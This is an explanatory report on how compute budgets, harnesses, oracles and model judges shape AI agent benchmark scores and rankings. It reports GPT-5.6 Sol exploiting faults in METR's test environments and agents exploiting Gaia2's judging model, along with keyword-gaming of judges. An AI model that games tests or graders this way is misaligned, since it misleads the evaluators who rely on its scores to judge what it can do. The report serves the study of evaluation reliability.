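McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. When an agent's history became too long, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. The table shows the six models' average gain from exceeding the usual budget.

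| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

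The same token limit can therefore lower scores substantially on one benchmark and have little effect on another. On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, but the table shows only a small gain because the usual limit is already close to 10 million. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

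Larger budgets tended to help newer models more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and on most benchmarks they solved tasks more consistently. Their token efficiency improved less regularly. A small budget can therefore make two generations look closer than they are, even if it leaves their order unchanged.

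The gains also depend on feedback that many users can't provide. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the harness reported to the agent whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A programmer with a good test suite can provide such feedback, but someone who doesn't know the answer to their own question can't.

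### Agents and people on the same budget

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, compared agents with human experts at 2, 8 and 32 hours. The agents did better than the experts at 2 hours but worse at 32. Those scores are now out of date. In an analysis of its time-horizon results, METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts on four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50%.

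Agents still led early and people later when METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR estimated how much human labour progress takes by interviewing two prolific contributors and having a language model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested that a further 1% improvement takes very roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then started six models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments on graphics processors accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost.

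GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, so the agents had little effect on overall progress. The Decoder points out that the test does not include the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

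METR's apple-picking model is one possible explanation for why running a successful agent twice doesn't double the gain. An agent quickly finds the kinds of improvement it is good at, like someone picking the apples within reach, so a second run finds few new ones. People find a wider range of improvements, so they overtake the agent when budgets are larger.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, as METR's own comparison shows:

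| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved. But GPT-5.5 comes first if human work is cheap, because the human curve then crosses both agents' curves early, where GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. Each agent's results are the same in every row. There are too few runs for either order to be reliable. The horizons also cover only agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better or worse than either would alone.

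### The 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's better-known time horizon rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours.

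METR usually pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length, *t*. Each agent attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. An 80% chance requires (*t*/*h*)^β = 1/4, so the 80% time horizon is *h*/4^(1/β).

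Two agents can therefore swap ranks when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. For example, agent C has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and agent D has one of 180 minutes. C's slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length and D's is 1.2 (in the formula, β is about 0.87 and 1.73). To reach an 80% chance of success, C needs tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(ln 4/0.6), or about 5, and D needs tasks shorter by a factor of about 2.2. Their 80% horizons are therefore about 48 minutes for C and 81 minutes for D.

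C and D have the same success rate on a 135-minute task. On a half-hour task, D succeeds 96% of the time and C 86%. On an eight-hour task, C succeeds 35% of the time and D 15%. D is the better choice for routine short jobs that nobody checks, and C for long jobs where an occasional success is valuable.

Real horizons also differ greatly between the two levels. On Time Horizon 1.1, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 as of 20 March 2026 were 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Its February estimates were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, before it corrected a mistake that had made every fitted curve too shallow. With the March figures, a model with a 50% horizon of six hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 90 minutes, so it would rank above Opus 4.6 at 80%.

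Actual models may not differ enough in slope for this to happen. METR tried many kinds of curve and tested how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A version with one slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that much of the difference between the models' fitted slopes is noise. If every model has the same slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for all models, and the two rankings can't differ. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizons become a little over 8 hours at 50% and about 1.6 hours at 80%.

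The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, which made its curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so no data constrain the curve beyond that length.

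The confidence intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the suite has few tasks for the range of lengths it covers. When METR moved 14 models to the new suite in January 2026, the new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). The measure therefore separates models several generations apart far more reliably than close rivals. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

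An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's 2025 estimate put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose work resembles the tasks it always solves would find it much more reliable than its horizon suggests.

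Budgets also affect time horizons. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to level off, but the AI Security Institute capped agents at 2.5 million tokens in one evaluation. Without the cap, the agents succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

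ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
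| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, but the harness makes a large difference at every setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Maximum reasoning was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, so lowering the setting does not necessarily save money.

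OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deleted history with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

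Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. When both use that harness, Astra still leads, but by about 55 points instead of 92.

The ranking of the top models may also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test, less than half of Astra's score in the Standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes a competing harness, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its software. If that result holds under ARC Prize's conditions, the two models are nearly tied when each uses a harness that suits it.

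### One harness for all or the best for each

Harnesses also affect scores on ordinary software work. Epoch AI reports that switching harness on SWE-bench Verified changes the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Smaller technical choices can matter too. The developer MiniMax reported that the same model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own interface and a standard one. On simple question sets, the wording of the prompt matters less. Epoch AI's scores for one model on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and settings, a spread that chance could explain.

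Large effects on scores do not necessarily change a ranking. If a better harness adds 10 points to every model, the order stays the same. A lower-ranked model overtakes a higher-ranked one only if its gain is larger by more than the gap between them. The leaders on SWE-bench Verified are often less than a point apart, so a slightly uneven effect can reorder them.

Using a single harness for every model holds the software constant, so differences in score are easier to attribute to the models. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for this reason, and it also believes a truly general system should cope with a minimal interface. Epoch AI warns that evaluators who customize the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test. A developer with more engineers can also do more of this tuning, and the ranking then partly reflects the engineers' work.

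A shared harness can unintentionally favour some models. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions that OpenAI's customers rarely meet. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous a model could be also have reason to use the best available harness, because a determined attacker would. Epoch AI therefore suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

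METR's procedure avoids some drawbacks of each approach. METR picks a harness for each model, fixes technical faults on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the agent on a separate, larger set for the score. This allows for differences between models without tuning the software on the scored tasks. Evaluators must still judge when they have tuned the software enough, and METR says a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

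Which ranking to use depends on what the reader is choosing. A company that only wants to swap the model inside its own software should look at results from a shared harness, preferably one like its own. A company buying a finished coding product should compare the products as sold. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels, so either company can use them if it compares only scores of the same kind.

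### Failures that short tests miss

Some failures are too rare to show up in a short test. Suppose agent E has a 2% chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in each hour of work, agent F has a 0.5% chance, and nothing else goes wrong. In one-hour tests they succeed 98% and 99.5% of the time, and a hundred runs of each would probably not show which is better. In a 40-hour job, E succeeds 45% of the time and F 82%.

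Other weaknesses appear only after an agent has worked for a while. PaperBench, published in 2025, found the same pattern as RE-Bench: agents did better than people when both had little time, but worse when both had more, so a test that stopped early would have ranked the agents first. In the ARC-AGI-3 harness that OpenAI examined, GPT-5.6 Sol began to lose the record of its earliest moves once its history passed 175,000 characters, a problem that a short game would not have revealed.

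More time can also make the final answer worse. McFadyen and colleagues normally scored each run by its best submission. For runs without feedback, they also calculated scores from the first or last submission, which is closer to what a user would receive. Success rates then fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models replaced correct answers with worse ones. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. McFadyen and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies in which longer runs reduced performance.

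In METR's NanoGPT runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR timed their final programs again. Training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast only by chance. To correct for this, METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes behind the surviving gains of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He rejected some as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required accuracy. He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes, Opus 4.8's gain falls from about 1.5% to 0.9% and GPT-5.5's from about 1% to 0.5%, so Opus 4.8 stays ahead.

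## How success is judged

METR timed the NanoGPT programs and the maintainer reviewed them, and the two methods gave different results for how much the agents had achieved.

Most agent benchmarks use one of four kinds of oracle. The table gives an example of how each can go wrong.

| Oracle | What it examines | Possible false pass | Possible false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | What the finished program does | A bug that no test covers | A correct program that uses a different function name from the tests |
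| Reference end state | The final records | A harmful step that leaves no trace in the records | A different result that would also satisfy the user |
| Human reviewer | Whatever the reviewer notices | Convincing work with a hidden fault | Sound work in a style the reviewer dislikes |
| Judging model | The work or the log, usually against written criteria | A confident claim to have finished | A correct answer in unexpected words |

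### How errors change a ranking

Let *s* be an agent's true success rate. The false-fail rate *f* is the share of its right solutions that the oracle rejects, and the false-pass rate *g* is the share of its wrong solutions that the oracle accepts. The observed pass rate is

*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*g*.

In an invented example, agent A actually solves 50% of tasks and agent B solves 55%. The oracle never rejects a right solution, but it accepts 30% of A's wrong ones and 10% of B's. A's observed pass rate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 65%, and B's is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 59.5%, so the worse agent leads by 5.5 points. B would lead if the oracle accepted more than about 22% of B's wrong solutions.

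The formula can also be written as *g* + *s*(1 − *f* − *g*). If every agent has the same *f* and *g*, and the two add up to less than 1, a higher true success rate always gives a higher observed one, but the gaps between agents shrink. With both rates at 10%, a true lead of 5 points becomes an observed lead of 4, which is harder to distinguish from luck. The expected order can reverse only if the oracle's error rates favor some agents over others.

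False passes matter most for weak agents and false fails for strong ones. If an agent truly succeeds 10% of the time, a false-pass rate of 10% adds 9 points to its score and a false-fail rate of 10% subtracts 1. At 90% true success, the false passes add 1 point and the false fails subtract 9. False fails therefore have more effect on the top of a leaderboard as agents improve.

An evaluator who knows an agent's false-fail rate *f* and false-pass rate *g* can recover its true success rate as (observed − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*). Estimating both rates requires experts to check samples of the agent's accepted and rejected solutions. Checking only accepted solutions gives the share of passes that are wrong, which is not the false-pass rate. For agent A, this share is 15/65, or 23%, while the false-pass rate is 30%. On SWE-bench Verified, stronger tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches,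 which is also a share of passes.

### What project maintainers accept

In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench's tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Two were from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 tasks and five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

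The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they would real contributions, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written a given patch. METR told them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Human reviewers therefore make mistakes too. If every merged patch counts as correct, their false-fail rate is about 32%. METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided every model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. This correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches as often as human ones. It raises every model's rate by the same proportion, so it cannot change their order.

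On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. When METR required only that a patch be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable one, scores again fell by about half.

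The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the reported problem. The maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, although many of Opus 4's failures were now only in code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

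METR also converted both sets of verdicts into 50% time horizons, and here the order of the models changes:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last, which fits the complaints about its code. But the order below first place is uncertain, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate beyond the data, and the models in the last column are only a few minutes apart. It is more certain that horizons are much longer when success is judged by the tests than by the maintainers.

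The study gives only weak evidence that the benchmark increasingly exaggerates progress. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

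METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise and resubmit. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The reviewers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the study is better evidence that test results differ from maintainers' judgments than it is of how current agents would rank under review.

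### Tests that reject right answers

METR assumed that a patch which failed the tests would also fail review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the tests reject correct patches. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

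In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task comes from a change that fixed three separate problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but still failed the task. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

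The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose to audit because a model kept failing them. It represents 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Although SWE-bench has flawed tests, a small check by METR suggests that many of the patches they reject are wrong. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones on only one of 27 tasks. METR did not choose the patches at random, so the check cannot establish how often the tests reject valid patches.

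Some agents also pass the flawed tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard, which allows at most 15 failures in 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones if it attempted them all. An agent can pass a flawed test by guessing what the project's developers did, or by having seen their solution in its training data. OpenAI found signs of such exposure in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. An agent that knows the original fix therefore has a lower false-fail rate, and this difference between agents can change a ranking.

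OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken ones (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review of the flagged tasks, human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

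The flaws in SWE-bench Pro can lower or raise scores. Strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions make correct solutions fail, while tests with poor coverage let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers saw poor coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

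Neither audit re-ranks the models without the flawed tasks, so the effect on the rankings is unknown. Removing those tasks would also leave fewer tasks to separate the leading models. OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, but its examples are public and anyone can check them against the original code.

### Comparing records and actions

When a task changes records instead of producing code, the evaluator can compare the final records with the expected ones. The benchmark τ-bench scores customer-service agents this way. The same kind of check exposed the double charge in CRM-Agent-Bench.

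An end-state check covers only the result, not the actions that led to it. Gaia2, a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone, therefore compares individual actions. *ARE* (2025), which introduced Gaia2, gives the example of an agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. The calendar ends up the same as if the agent had been right the first time, but a record of its actions includes the mistake.

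The Gaia2 verifier starts from a list, written by people, of the changes needed to complete the task. The agent can read whatever it likes, but its changes have to match the list:

1. The agent must have used the same tools for its changes, the same number of times.
2. Each change on the list must match one of the agent's. Details such as the identity of an email must be identical, and a judging model decides whether free text, such as the body of the email, is equivalent.
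3. Steps that depend on each other must come in the right order, and any step with a deadline must fall within the time allowed.

These rules assume that each task has only one acceptable set of changes. An agent that sends the right message through a different messaging app fails, even if the user wouldn't mind.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared the verifier's verdicts with people's on 450 runs. Of the runs the verifier accepted, 99% were real successes, and it accepted 95% of all real successes. When the verifier's language model judged whole runs by itself, given all the actions and criteria, only 53% of the runs it accepted were real successes, and it accepted 83% of all real successes.

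These figures imply that about 31% of the 450 runs truly succeeded and that the judge alone accepted about a third of the failures. By the error formula, the judge alone would have produced a pass rate of about 48%, compared with 30% for the full verifier. Most of the improvement came from giving the judge less to decide, though the model was Llama 3.3 70B and a stronger one would probably do better alone.

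Gaia2 checks exact details, order and timing without a judging model, but its full verifier still uses one for free text. It therefore only partly supports Patel and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that evaluators can do without judging models. Their other example, a system called Condition Insight, compares a model's assessment of industrial equipment with the output of fixed rules. Agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.91 when its developers constrained the prompt. This comparison needs no judging model, but it measures how well the model follows the rules, so an assessment that repeats a mistake in the rules counts as correct.

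### How well models judge

Benchmarks that ask for research reports often use a model as the judge, because a report has no tests to pass or end state to match. The judge typically receives a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements, and decides whether the report meets each one.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 decisions about whether a requirement was met. About two-thirds of the decisions concerned research reports, and the rest concerned logs of coding agents. Two groups of people labelled every case independently and then resolved their disagreements, which took about 500 hours. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. This is the average of the share of met requirements that a model recognized as met and the share of unmet requirements that it recognized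 as unmet.

The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding logs, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators, compared with the final labels, averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on logs, so the best models were about as accurate as trained people. Several other models scored below 75% on coding logs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% overall but only 72.1% on requirements about tool use.

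A judge's balanced accuracy, 1 − (*f* + *g*)/2, determines how much it shrinks the differences between agents. A true gap in the share of requirements met shrinks by about a fifth at 89.4% balanced accuracy and by half at 75%.

A judge can go wrong on a simple question. In one case, it had to check whether an assistant kept its hidden instructions to itself. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant rightly refused, but it gave the hidden rule as its reason. The judge approved the refusal and missed that the assistant had revealed the rule.

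Other comparisons also found that judges agree closely with people on concrete requirements. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare paperwork, people agreed with the judge on 93.3% of reviews and with each other on 93.3% of steps. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports 96% agreement between its judge and a human over 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human, which suggests that much of the remaining error is random.

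Judges do worse when the evidence is scattered or the standard is vague. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found them reliable on narrow questions, such as whether a coding agent had tampered with its environment, but weak on whether it had followed its instructions, because that required following a whole log. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents explained how parts of a language model work. Judges and people agreed on how accurate the result was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether the agent's plan to check its explanation was sound, with a kappa of 0.48, and people also agreed less with each other on that question.

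A judge's ranking above human experts means little when the experts disagree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts which of two AI-written research reports was better. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The judge looks better than a typical expert here, but the test had only 50 human verdicts on ten pairs of reports, and it shows more clearly that the experts had hardly any shared standard. The result also does not hold for all expert work. Patel and colleagues cite a test on industrial maintenance in which the judge's reliability was 0.61 on a similar scale, below the 0.74 to 0.82 among people.

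### Unequal treatment by a judge

A judge can agree closely with people and still rank agents unfairly, because it may favour some agents over others. HealthAdminBench checked its judge only on work by Claude Opus 4.6, and SkillForgeBench only on work by Claude Opus 4.8. These checks cannot show whether either judge would be as accurate about another model whose reports are longer or more confident.

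Peng, Qi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which verdicts changed with the order of the answers or the wording of the question. If a judge favors whichever answer comes first, an agent whose answer is always first benefits, so an evaluator can ask twice with the order reversed. In the team's own tests, weaker judges were more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Asking about several requirements at once saved money but reduced accuracy. Taking the majority of several verdicts helped, though each extra vote added less. Voting removes random errors but doesn't correct a bias that affects every vote.

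A weak judge may also miss differences in quality entirely. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared writing by human experts with writing by the model Muse Spark 1.1 in three fields, and found that a weak judge could not tell them apart. A leaderboard that used this judge would rank the two equally. Switching to a stronger judge could then change the ranking even if the work stayed the same.

The problem grows when developers tune an agent to its judge, for example by trying many versions of its instructions and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts all of its successes and 10% of its failures, for a score of 55%. One change to the instructions raises true success to 52% and the score to 56.8%. Another leaves true success at 50% but makes the failures more convincing, so the judge accepts 20% of them. The developers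 keep this second change because it raises the score to 60%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which an automatic optimizer found that the judge responded to certain keywords, without being directed to this weakness. Copying the expected wording raised the score more easily than making the work more precise.

Tuning the judge can also cause overfitting. The same paper describes a code-quality judge that its developers tuned on ten examples, and it came to fit those ten better than it fit human judgment in general. Over six rounds of changes, its exact agreement with experts' grades on 54 repositories rose from 46.3% to 51.9%, or by only three repositories. In the most successful round, the developers left the rubric unchanged and made the judge write its reasons before its score.

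Exact checks make this kind of tuning harder but do not rule it out. When the ARE team trained agents against the Gaia2 verifier, the agents exploited its judging model, so the team added a check that the agents' messages made sense.

### When breaking the rules counts as success

A test can confirm that an agent reached the required result, but the evaluator must decide how to treat a result the agent reached by breaking the rules. In June 2026, this decision changed a model's estimated ability by a factor of more than 20.

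METR (2026) was measuring the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
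|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at a task. It cheats in three, and of the other seven it succeeds in five and fails in two. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 71% (5/7) if the evaluator leaves them out. The effect was much larger for Sol because the choice affected several of the long tasks that largely determine the horizon. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data on some of those tasks, which explains why the interval was so wide.

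The ranking also changes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR's usual rule suits a buyer who has no use for results obtained by cheating. It can understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. Leaving out the runs where Sol cheated avoids penalizing it for them, but assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That is too generous if Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve. Counting cheating as success measures whether Sol can pass the test by any means, which is weak evidence of whether it can do the job the test represents.

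All three figures also depend on how much cheating METR detected. Under the usual rule, a cheating run that goes unnoticed is wrongly counted as a pass. METR adds that the task wording and harness instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might record a different rate for the same model.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

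## How a score becomes overfitted

A score can rise without any gain in ability even when nobody cheats. Developers try many changes to an agent and keep the ones that raise its score, and some of those changes help only on the test.

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation without doing well on the target distribution. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One of the paper's examples is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a program learns to drive a car up a hill. Researchers already know the best solution. A program with that solution built in beats every program that has to learn it, but it has learned nothing and would be no use on another problem.

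Whiteson and colleagues define fitting as specializing in the target distribution at the expense of everything else, and they distinguish it from overfitting. Whether an agent is overfitted therefore depends on what it is for. For example, a developer can raise an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by tuning it to Django, which supplies many of the benchmark's tasks. This is useful fitting for a company that works only with Django, but overfitting for one that writes mobile apps, because it doesn't make the agent any better at that company's work.

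An agent can score lower on the target distribution than on a benchmark without being overfitted. If it passes 80% of the benchmark and 60% of a company's own repairs, the repairs may simply be harder. Comparing changes in the two scores is more informative. If a new version of the agent passes 90% of the benchmark and 63% of the repairs, it has gained 10 points on one and 3 on the other, which suggests that much of the benchmark gain did not carry over to the repairs. This comparison is still imperfect, because the benchmark may contain more tasks that were slightly too hard for the old version.

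Whiteson and colleagues assume a designer who wants the highest score even if the agent will not generalize. They add that real designers' bias is usually unintentional. They wanted an evaluation that even a selfish designer could not manipulate, so that honest designers would not have to worry about their own biases.

### Five places where overfitting can sit

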